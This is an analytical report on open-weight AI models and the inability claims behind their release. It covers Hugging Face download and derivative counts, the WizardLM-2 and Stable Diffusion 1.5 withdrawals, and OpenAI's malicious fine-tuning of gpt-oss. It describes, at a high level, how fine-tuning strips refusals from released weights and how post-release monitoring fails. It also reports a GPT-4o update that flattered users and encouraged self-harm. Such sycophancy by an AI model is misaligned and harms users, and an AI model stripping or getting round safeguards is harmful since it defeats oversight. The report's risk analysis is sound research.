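# What remains observable after a model's weights are openly released

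## What a developer claims before release and what it can no longer see afterwards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. A current language model has billions of them, and they hold most of what its developer paid for, so anyone with the files and a large enough computer can run, study and change the model without an account or permission. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude models are not open-weight, and their users send text to a hosted service and get text back without receiving the weights.

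The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, places open weights on a scale of seven levels of access. The scale runs from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to releases that include the training data and code with no limits on use. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most of their developers do not release the data and training code. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

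Developers first train a language model in a very large run on text, which produces a base model. Later training, called post-training, includes fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards the better attempts. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Someone who downloads the weights can continue the training, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost, and can remove the refusals. Developers have tried fine-tuning methods meant to resist this, but a few dozen training examples can undo them in minutes, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

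A derivative is made by fine-tuning or compressing another model's weights, or merging them with a second model's. Most public derivatives are on model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face where people store, describe and download weights. In distillation, a developer instead trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model picks up abilities from its source but contains no copied weights by which to recognise it.

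### The inability claim

Before release, a developer needs some reason to think that the model will not enable serious harm. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to AI and distinguishes several kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. In a control argument, the claim is that the system cannot do it given the safeguards around it, and in a trustworthiness argument, that it could but reliably will not. The sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "inability" in the same sense, to mean that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries.

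After open release, users can fairly quickly delete a filter that sits outside the model or fine-tune away a disposition inside it. But if the model never had a skill, there is no safeguard to remove. Arguments for open release therefore rely heavily on claims about what the model cannot do.

Goemans and colleagues apply their template to cyberattacks. Its top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide this claim into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers can hardly test that directly, so they use capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. The scores of people at different skill levels set the thresholds.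 The claim holds for that risk model if the non-expert working with the model still scores below the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

A low score means little if the testers did not try hard to bring out the most a model can do, which the field calls elicitation. Goemans and colleagues tie the amount of elicitation required to the attacker in question. Modest effort may be enough for amateurs, but for sophisticated attackers they want the best methods known: prompts refined over many rounds, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work through many steps by itself, and fine-tuning on relevant data. They concede that even this may not match a state, which may own a private collection of software vulnerabilities that is better training material than anything the testers have. To allow for this gap, they would set the thresholds conservatively.

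One branch of the template depends on what happens after release. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but it cannot list novel ones. For those, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer will monitor the model's use and the wider threat landscape, revise the safety case when something new turns up, and take the model offline promptly if the case is failing. They note that an open-weight developer cannot take the model offline, because others can copy and redistribute it. They also acknowledge that the argument could fail if monitoring does not catch harms from downstream use of open models in time. They conclude that an open release may need more foresight and broader risk modelling, but they do not write a version of the template for it.

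### How open release changes the wording

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, supply part of it. Their framework, a joint product of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, asks developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights through fine-tuning, instead of how the model behaves as shipped. One can write the resulting claim compactly. Let W be the released weights and X the dangerous task. Let M(b, d, s) be the set of all modifications that an actor with budget b, data d and skill s could make. The open-weight inability claim is then:

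ability at X of m(W) < threshold, for every m in M(b, d, s)

An ordinary pre-release test of the shipped model checks only the member of that set where m changes nothing. A developer can check some others by acting as an attacker and fine-tuning its own model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. But it cannot check them all, because downstream actors can change the model in many other ways. Besides fine-tuning, Tse and colleagues list steering, model editing, pruning, merging and distillation, and people can also combine these or give the model dangerous documents while it runs.

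Without the limits b, d and s, the claim is false for every model, because an actor with unlimited money and data could train a dangerous one with or without the released weights. If the limits are vague, nobody can test the claim. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to fix these before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. This would also prevent a developer from redrawing the limits after release to exclude someone's demonstration of the dangerous ability.

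For an open release, the limits should account for what the strongest actor willing to share can produce. Tse and colleagues set out four tiers of actor: ordinary users who run what they find, skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose expertise, data and computing power match a developer's own. A separate, more generous claim for ordinary users would be unreliable, because a professional team can strip or retrain a model and post the result for ordinary users to download and run. The non-expert in the cyber example therefore has to count as a person equipped with the best derivative that anyone has published.

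The set M also grows after release, as better fine-tuning methods, new datasets and stronger models to distil from appear. Work that exceeds a given budget one year may fall within it the next. A developer of open weights can retest its model, but if the results are bad it can only publish them, whereas the operator of a hosted model can also restrict access.

### What a host sees and what is left

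*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which reached over 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but people who preferred the faulty one or never heard of the fix would have kept using it.

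The operator of a hosted service can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot observe how the model is used or trace a given case of abuse to anyone. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect signals instead, such as the derivatives that people post publicly and the abuse that companies detect on comparable hosted models. The table compares what is available to a host with what remains after release.

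| What a host has | What remains after open release | Who sees it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, customer checks, volume of use | Download counts | The hub, and anyone who opens the model's page | Within about a month; never for copies that people pass on privately |
| Records of customers' fine-tuning jobs | Declared derivatives | Anyone who searches the hub | On upload, if the maker uploads at all and names the base model |
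| The same records | Hidden derivatives | Researchers who compare weights or outputs | After someone suspects a link and obtains a copy |
| Refused and blocked requests | Safety-removed variants, altered so that they no longer refuse | Anyone who searches the hub | On upload; never for private variants |
| Its own repeat tests, and the power to act on them | Outside capability tests | The testers, then their readers | After the testers have adapted the model, run the tests and decided to publish |
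| Complaints and flagged conversations | Community reports | Forum readers, journalists, incident databases | After a user notices a problem and reports it |
| Prompts and patterns of abuse | Traces of use, such as malware that calls the model | Security researchers | After an attack or a scan of the internet |
| Warnings from other companies | Abuse of comparable hosted models | The companies that run them | Often early, but about a different model |

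Nearly every entry in the second column depends on someone else choosing to upload a model, name its base model, or publish a test. Someone who fine-tunes the weights on rented machines and keeps the result private leaves behind only one download, or none if a friend gave them the files.

A host's view is also incomplete. Providers often know little about what their customers' products do downstream, and Tse and colleagues point out that customers have also overridden safeguards through fine-tuning APIs. But a host has records it can search once it knows what to look for. Nobody has equivalent records for open weights, and the literature on monitoring does not always cover this gap. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, covers only a system and the components it interacts with, and leaves the diffusion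 of models out of scope.

### Two withdrawals

On 15 April 2024 a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a family of language models. The team had fine-tuned the largest from Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model by Mistral AI. Microsoft deleted the files from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The next day the team apologised in a public post, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step before release. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) reproduces the post.

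By then several people had downloaded the models and uploaded them again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, and the project's own Discord channel appeared to carry a link to a list of mirrors. Someone posted a copy of the smallest version on Hugging Face and described it as a re-upload of files that Microsoft had taken down. A surviving copy of the largest version has shown 9,808 downloads in a month on its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. OctoAI, a hosting company that had no part in making the model, had put it on its servers just before the deletion. OctoAI kept offering the model under a different name and ran the missing safety test itself. The results, in OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, appeared after the weights had spread.

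The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was old and hugely popular when its publisher, the New York company Runway, removed it. Runway had made it with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, a dataset used to train this and other image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse images. It also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, days after the researcher David Evan Harris had asked the company why it was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

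Users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the preceding month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Civitai, another hub, still offered it along with hundreds of derivatives, according to the same article. Hugging Face had a third-party copy by 7 September, nine days after the removal, and its *SD v1.5* page has listed that copy with 2.36 million downloads. The difference between the two download figures does not reliably measure the effect of the withdrawal, because they come from different dates and download counts are a crude measure.

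Removing a model from the main hubs puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the UK AI Security Institute also expects it to slow the model's spread. But the inability claim is about people with a budget, data and skill, who are the most likely to have kept a copy or to know where to find one. Withdrawal also reduces what the developer can still observe. The original page gave it one download count and one place to look for declared derivatives, but the remaining copies sit under several names on several sites.

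### What silence is worth

The open-weight claim covers every modification within the stated limits, so a single one that crosses the threshold refutes it. A state laboratory that crosses the threshold by spending ten times the stated budget does not refute the claim, and neither does a variant with its safeguards removed that answers every dangerous question but gets the answers wrong. But no number of failed attempts to cross the threshold proves the claim. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety.

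Months after a release, the usual evidence is that nobody has publicly made the model do the dangerous thing. How reassuring this is depends on whether a failure would have come to light. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety case, and doing so here makes the point exact. Let p be the probability, before release, that the inability claim is false. Let v be the probability that, if it is false, the failure will have become public by now. Assume that nobody reports a failure when the claim is true. Bayes' rule then gives:

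P(claim false, given silence) = p(1 − v) / [p(1 − v) + (1 − p)]

If p is 0.2 and v is 0.3, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the result is 0.14 / 0.94, or about 0.15, so silence has barely changed the estimate. If v is 0.9, the numerator falls to 0.02 and the result to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 0.02. If v is zero, the probability stays at 0.2 however long the silence lasts. These inputs are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A quiet year can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on v.

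For open weights, v is the probability that someone within the limits makes the modification that works, multiplied by the probability that the result then surfaces and somebody connects it with the right model. If these are 0.5 and 0.6, v is 0.3. Academic researchers raise both probabilities because they try modifications and publish them. Criminals and states may raise the first while trying to lower the second, so v is probably smallest for the failures that matter most. A derivative with no record of its lineage, meaning the models it came from, also lowers v, because a failure that surfaces may be attributed to the wrong model or to none.

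If each half-year brought an independent 0.3 chance of exposure, three silent half-years would lower the probability from 0.2 to about 0.08. Waiting probably helps less than that, because the chances are unlikely to be independent. If the only people able to make the modification prefer to keep quiet, the third half-year of silence adds no evidence beyond the first, and meanwhile the set of feasible modifications has grown. A field indicator is something measured after release that would show whether an assumption behind the claim still holds. For an inability claim, it is useful to the extent that it raises v. Another million downloads would raise v only if some of the people downloading the model also test the limits of what it can do and publish what they find.

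## Hugging Face: what downloads and declared derivatives measure

The first figures a developer can look up after an open release are on the model's Hugging Face page, which shows its downloads in the last month and lists the derivatives whose makers named it as their parent. Journalists and policy analysts quote the download count and the number of derivatives as measures of how far a model has spread. How well they measure spread depends on Hugging Face's counting rules and on what uploaders choose to declare.

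### How the hub counts a download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files called a repository. Developers usually split the weights of a large model across many files, so counting every file would turn one download into dozens. Hugging Face instead counts requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. By default the query file is a small one such as config.json, which describes the model's structure. Most programs read this file before they load the weights. Hugging Face counts these requests on its own servers and collects no extra information from the user.

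The count includes both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details such as its size or version, often to check whether a saved copy is current. A server that restarts every hour and makes this check each time can add 24 downloads a day without fetching the weights again. The rule differs for GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on personal computers, because every GGUF file counts. Someone who copies a repository with eight compressed versions of one model therefore adds eight downloads, although Hugging Face expects most people to take a single file.

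Downloads can also go uncounted. In a thread on the hub's forum, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a user asked about two models whose counts stayed at zero. According to one reply, the likely causes were that the repositories contained no recognised query file or that people were using code that fetched the weights directly and skipped that file. Someone could also fetch the weights directly to avoid being counted.

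Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* shows organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans both monthly and all-time downloads, broken down by repository. Users in another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, reported all-time totals that had fallen from one day to the next. One reply advised treating the drops as revisions to the counter, and added that outsiders could not tell a correction from a bug.

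### What the hub's own logs show

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the hub's complete download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of its nine authors were at Hugging Face, and the team had internal data that let it tell users apart. The paper counts at most one download of a model per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models account for 97.6% of all downloads, or 2.2 billion. This is still not a count of people, since someone who loads a model every working day adds about 20 downloads a month.

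Old models still had far more downloads than their use could explain. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses any more. Automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download it. To exclude such downloads, the researchers often counted only those made within a year of a model's creation.

They also ranked the models created between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 2.8% of downloads. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4%, and an "archive" copy of it came fifth with 1.1%. The original dates from 2022, so both entries must be re-uploads of the model that Runway withdrew in August 2024. Together the re-uploads had more downloads than R1, and none of those downloads would have appeared on Runway's own page.

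Compressed copies take downloads away from the original page too. In the same ranking, the account lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for personal computers, had 16.4% of downloads, against 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Hugging Face's logs also omit downloads from other hubs, such as Civitai, and files that people pass on privately. A hosting company needs to download a model only once to serve it to any number of customers, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2. Longpre and colleagues decided against measuring use through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosted models and publishes rankings, because its range of models and users was too limited and its figures favoured models without an API elsewhere.

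Most other analysts have only the public counter. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports figures from the public dashboard that accompanies the Longpre study. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the same dashboard to rank the year's most popular models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, tracks a set of language models that it considers representative. Its *8 plots that explain the state of open models* covers 1,152 of them. The Interconnects team publishes longer analyses as *The ATOM Report* (2026) and now updates the main data daily, according to its post *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

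| Source | Downloads | Models covered | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 2.2 billion, at most one per user, model and day | 851,000 models of all kinds | June 2020 to August 2025 |
| The Decoder | 2.7 billion Chinese, 1.7 billion American | Popular new models | 2025 |
| Praas and colleagues | Over 750 million | Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion weights | 2025 |
| *The ATOM Report* | Chinese models ahead of American ones by over 400 million | Open models, grouped by region | November 2023 to March 2026 |

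These figures are hard to reconcile. The Decoder's percentages imply about 6.1 billion downloads for new models alone, nearly three times what Longpre and colleagues counted for almost the whole hub over five years. Chinese developers account for 44.2% of downloads in The Decoder's figures but 17.1% in the Longpre ranking of new models. Longpre and colleagues call the dashboard's results only "slightly different" from their own, which seems inconsistent with a gap that large.

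Attribution may explain much of the difference between the Longpre ranking and The Decoder's table. If a volunteer compresses one of Alibaba's Qwen models and uploads the result, an analyst can credit the downloads to the volunteer or to Alibaba. Unaffiliated users and international online groups together have 57.6% of downloads in the Longpre ranking, compared with 21.1% in The Decoder's table. To credit the original developer, an analyst has to know which model the upload was made from, and for most models the only record of that is what the uploader entered.

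### Parents that uploaders declare

Uploaders describe their models in a text file called a model card. Its header has a field, base_model, for the parent model, and the hub recognises four kinds of link: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantisation. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained without changing the original ones. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. The hub builds a family tree from these entries, but the tree can be incomplete or wrong because uploaders can leave the field blank or enter the wrong model, by mistake or deliberately.

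Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, collected the model cards of all 1.82 million public models on 25 June 2025. The 31% of models with a declared parent or child accounted for 88% of downloads, and most of those downloads were of models that others had built on. Of the roughly 540,000 declared derivatives, 79% were fine-tunes (including adapters), 19% were quantised copies and 2% were merges. Quantising a model usually adds no new ability, so the quantised copies are little evidence of whether someone has taught a model something dangerous.

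The remaining 69% of models include both originals and fine-tunes whose uploaders left the field empty. To find out how often uploaders omit the parent, Chen and colleagues checked 378 models drawn at random from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models. The declared links were almost always right (97%), but they covered only 69% of the links that existed. If the same rates held across the hub, it would have had about 760,000 derivatives rather than 540,000. The real gap is probably wider, because popular models tend to be better documented than obscure ones, and the researchers could count a link as missing only if they could identify the parent some other way. Comparing weights can reveal some of the parents that uploaders left out.

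Other fields were missing more often. In the same sample, 83% of models had no performance figures, 28% had no licence, and 77% of those that should have named their training data did not. For an inability claim, the missing dataset names matter most, because a model fine-tuned on virology papers and one fine-tuned on customer emails look the same on the hub if neither card names the dataset.

Hugging Face's record also changes as people delete and update models. Over 17 weekly snapshots in 2025, people added an average of 27,311 models a week and deleted 6,190. At that rate, they delete more than 300,000 models a year, so someone who searches in December for derivatives of a model released in January will miss those uploaded and deleted in between. About one model in ten changed during the snapshots, but the metadata reflected only 0.1% of the update information.

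Models often have many derivatives because they are convenient to work with. The model with the most declared dependents in the study, 32,497, was Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion weights and is cheap to retrain. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that the whole Qwen family had over 100,000 derivatives on the hub by March 2026. People who want to learn fine-tuning, or to run a model on a phone, choose small models. Inability claims are most in doubt for large models, which fewer people can afford to modify. Interconnects' "relative adoption metric" adjusts downloads for a model's age and size, which makes comparisons between large and small models fairer.

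A complete family tree would still not predict how a derivative behaves. Chen and colleagues ran safety benchmarks on 105 pairs of parent and derivative, covering false statements, resistance to prompts that try to break the safeguards, and hidden instructions in the input. Adapters changed the results little, while ordinary fine-tuning increased the risks. Merged models tended to score at the extreme of one parent rather than between the two. These benchmarks measure reliability and safeguards, so nobody can infer from them whether a derivative has gained a dangerous skill.

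### A forecast of 1.3 billion downloads

A developer or regulator might hope to predict from the first weeks how far a model will spread, and prepare accordingly. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations. They used it mainly for the number of fine-tunes made from a base model, and in an appendix for downloads. The cumulative count c at time t after release is:

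c(t) = m (e^(λΦ(z)) − 1), where z = (ln t − μ) / σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The immediacy μ sets how soon interest peaks, the longevity σ how slowly it fades, and the fitness λ how attractive the model is compared with others. The constant m only sets the scale, and Bhandari and colleagues fix it at 1 for fine-tunes. Differentiating the formula shows the assumption behind it:

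dc/dt = λ (c + m) × dΦ/dt

New fine-tunes are assumed to arrive in proportion to the number a model already has, multiplied by its appeal and by a factor that eventually shrinks with age. This assumption is reasonable for citations, since readers find papers through other papers, and it suits fine-tunes fairly well because people choose base models that others have already worked with. It is weaker for downloads, because an automated test fetches the same model every night whether or not it is popular.

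Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release on 20 January 2025, which meant by early April. The exact figure for that date is hard to recover because, as they note, Hugging Face gives a model's total without its history, and they had to record daily totals themselves. But an upper limit can be calculated from the Longpre study. R1 had 2.8% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and those downloads cannot exceed the 2.2 billion for all models since 2020. R1 therefore had at most 62 million downloads by August, under 5% of the prediction, more than four months after the forecast's deadline.

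The test is slightly unfair to the forecast, which used the public counter, including repeat downloads, while the ceiling comes from cleaned logs. But for the forecast to hold, the public counter would have to record at least 21 downloads for every download in the cleaned logs. Other public counts make this implausible. Reaching 1.3 billion downloads in 75 days requires an average of 520 million a month, but the scale of the monthly chart in *The ATOM Report* ends at 250 million for an entire region. Praas and colleagues report just over 750 million downloads for the whole of 2025 for the small Qwen2.5 models, which were among the most popular that year.

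Errors of this size are easy to make with this formula. With m at 1, lowering the exponent by one seventh, from 21 to 18, cuts the predicted downloads from about 1.3 billion to about 66 million. Twenty days of steep growth can hardly be enough to estimate the exponent that precisely, because a hugely attractive model and a moderately attractive one whose interest peaks early look much alike at the start. R1 also had an exceptional burst of press coverage in its first weeks, and a curve fitted to downloads from those weeks will project the burst forward.

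Bhandari and colleagues report that the curve fits most models' fine-tune counts well but fails for some with sudden jumps, where the estimates of λ reach 100,000 or more. Fitting past data is also much easier than forecasting, since a curve with three adjustable numbers can match many smooth trends. A monitoring plan based on the first three weeks of R1's downloads would have overestimated its spread by a factor of about 20, and a similar plan could underestimate the spread of a model that takes off late.

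### From downloads to an inability claim

Suppose a developer did know how many separate people hold the weights. Call that number N, and let q be the chance that any one of them makes the model perform the dangerous task within the claim's limits. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in ten million, P is about 10% with a million holders and about 63% with ten million. Wide distribution therefore makes it much more likely that somebody finds out if the inability claim is false. If the claim is true, q is zero, and P stays at zero however many people have the model. The download count can be the same in both cases, so it is not evidence for or against the claim.

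A higher count raises v, the probability that a failure would have become public by now, only because it makes it more likely that someone produces the dangerous modification. It doesn't make that person more likely to publish it. N is also poorly known. Hugging Face had 18 million users in September 2026, according to Nvidia's announcement that it would buy the company, so 1.3 billion downloads of R1 would have meant about 70 per user. Automated traffic makes N look larger than it is, and private copies make it look smaller.

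Download counts are also a poor guide to which derivative would refute a claim that a model cannot do something. baeke.info (2026), summarising an analysis of 2.96 million repositories, reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which was reasonable for a study of market power. When testing an inability claim, the same cutoff could exclude the only derivative that refutes it, because that derivative may never be downloaded by anyone except its maker.

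Declared derivatives are more useful, because testers can download and test each one. They can skip most of the quantised copies, look for fine-tunes on biology or security data, and pick out the variants whose makers advertise that they removed the refusals. The list then serves as a sampling frame for capability tests. Its length indicates how many people could modify the model and were willing to post the result, but doesn't measure what they achieved.

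### Nvidia's purchase of the hub

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of 4 December the sale still needed clearance from regulators, and the companies aimed to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the recent upheaval in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed the plan.

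The US Justice Department is asking whether acquiring Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the hub to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Beyond these competition questions, the deal would also give Nvidia control of the hub's records. Nvidia would decide which requests count as a download, how long to keep the logs and which researchers may use them. It would be setting these rules for a ranking in which it competes. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), the company's chief executive, describes Nvidia as the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models.

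Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that users will not need Nvidia's chips. He also offers help with safety and model evaluation. If that help came to include testing uploaded derivatives for dangerous abilities, it would be more useful for monitoring inability claims than any download count. The announcement contains no commitment on the download logs. Longpre and colleagues could filter out repeated downloads only because Hugging Face shared its internal logs, and the data they released end in August 2025. In its spring review of open models, Hugging Face (2026) recommended outside analyses by Interconnects and the Data Provenance Initiative, the group behind much of the Longpre study.

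## gpt-oss: an inability claim tested before release

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. The names give the models' approximate size in billions of weights. The larger one fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, which cloud companies rent out by the hour. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how far an attacker could get. It published an outline of the method and the results, so outsiders can work out what OpenAI's conclusion depends on and what they would have to watch.

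### Two claims about one release

OpenAI judged the model against the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted product launched in July 2025, as High in biology and had placed o3, a slightly older hosted model, below that level.

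OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) claims that gpt-oss-120b does not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after adversarial fine-tuning with the company's own training tools. It also claims that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because other open models already scored about as well.

The comparative claim can be true even if the inability claim is false. If several open models had already reached High, one more would add little to the existing danger. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the test, that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models past the High threshold without any single release looking like a big step.

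### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined a technically skilled attacker with good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. In the notation M(b, d, s), they put a rough number on the budget b and described the data d and the skill s in words.

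They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist material, some of it on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

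The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts and o3. Most of the biology tests use harmless questions about skills that a weapon-maker would also need.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two baselines, about level with o3 |
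| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | Below both, and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same task with unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the experts and o3 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated networks to attack from start to finish | None | 0% without hints, like o3 |

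The accounts differ slightly on the tacit knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3, but OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best model, and Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind it. The gap is so small that it hardly matters which model scored higher.

The two tests of laboratory troubleshooting matter more, because the model fell clearly short of experts on them. The paper shows these scores only in a chart. Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary, lists the fine-tuned model at about 28% on ProtocolQA and 26% on TroubleshootingBench, versus 39% and 32% for o3. These figures are consistent with the ranking in OpenAI's text, but they are a second-hand transcription.

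For the comparative claim, Wallace and colleagues tested three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss, but on TroubleshootingBench gpt-oss did significantly better than all three, even before the malicious fine-tuning. On four further tests with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than R1 with a browser. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

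### What the reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations. According to its model card, OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging procedures. It also built TroubleshootingBench because answers to questions about published procedures might already be in a model's training data.

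METR (2025) was least satisfied with the threshold for High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what these were or how it had chosen them. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for calling gpt-oss less than High therefore rested on one kind of task, and outsiders could not see how much weight OpenAI gave it.

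The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's published account. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI turned down a suggestion to measure how well an open model could answer the questions that a closed one refuses. An attacker might put most questions to a stronger closed model and use gpt-oss only for the rest. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, which are mostly harmless, so the measurement would reveal little. That is a fair point about the tests, but the combined attack remains unmeasured.

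### From assumptions to indicators

One can turn an assumption into a field indicator by asking what observable change would make it false and where that change would become public. OpenAI's conclusion depends on at least five assumptions. The first four support the inability claim, and the fifth supports the comparative claim.

| Assumption in August 2025 | Field indicator | Public source | Reading that would count against the claim |
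|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have a seven-figure computing budget and some specialist data, but no more | Cost, data and skill behind the most ambitious fine-tunes of gpt-oss-120b | Model cards on Hugging Face, papers, GPU rental prices | Someone releases a derivative that beats OpenAI's malicious version on laboratory troubleshooting |
| OpenAI's 2025 training methods bring out nearly everything the weights can do | Gains from newer post-training that starts from the same weights | Papers and model cards with scores before and after training | A retrained gpt-oss matches o3 on laboratory troubleshooting or clearly beats it at hacking |
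| A simple browser and command line are enough to show what the model can do with tools | Difference in score between simple and advanced agent software, with the weights unchanged | Public benchmarks for biology and hacking agents | gpt-oss completes an attack on a simulated network without hints |
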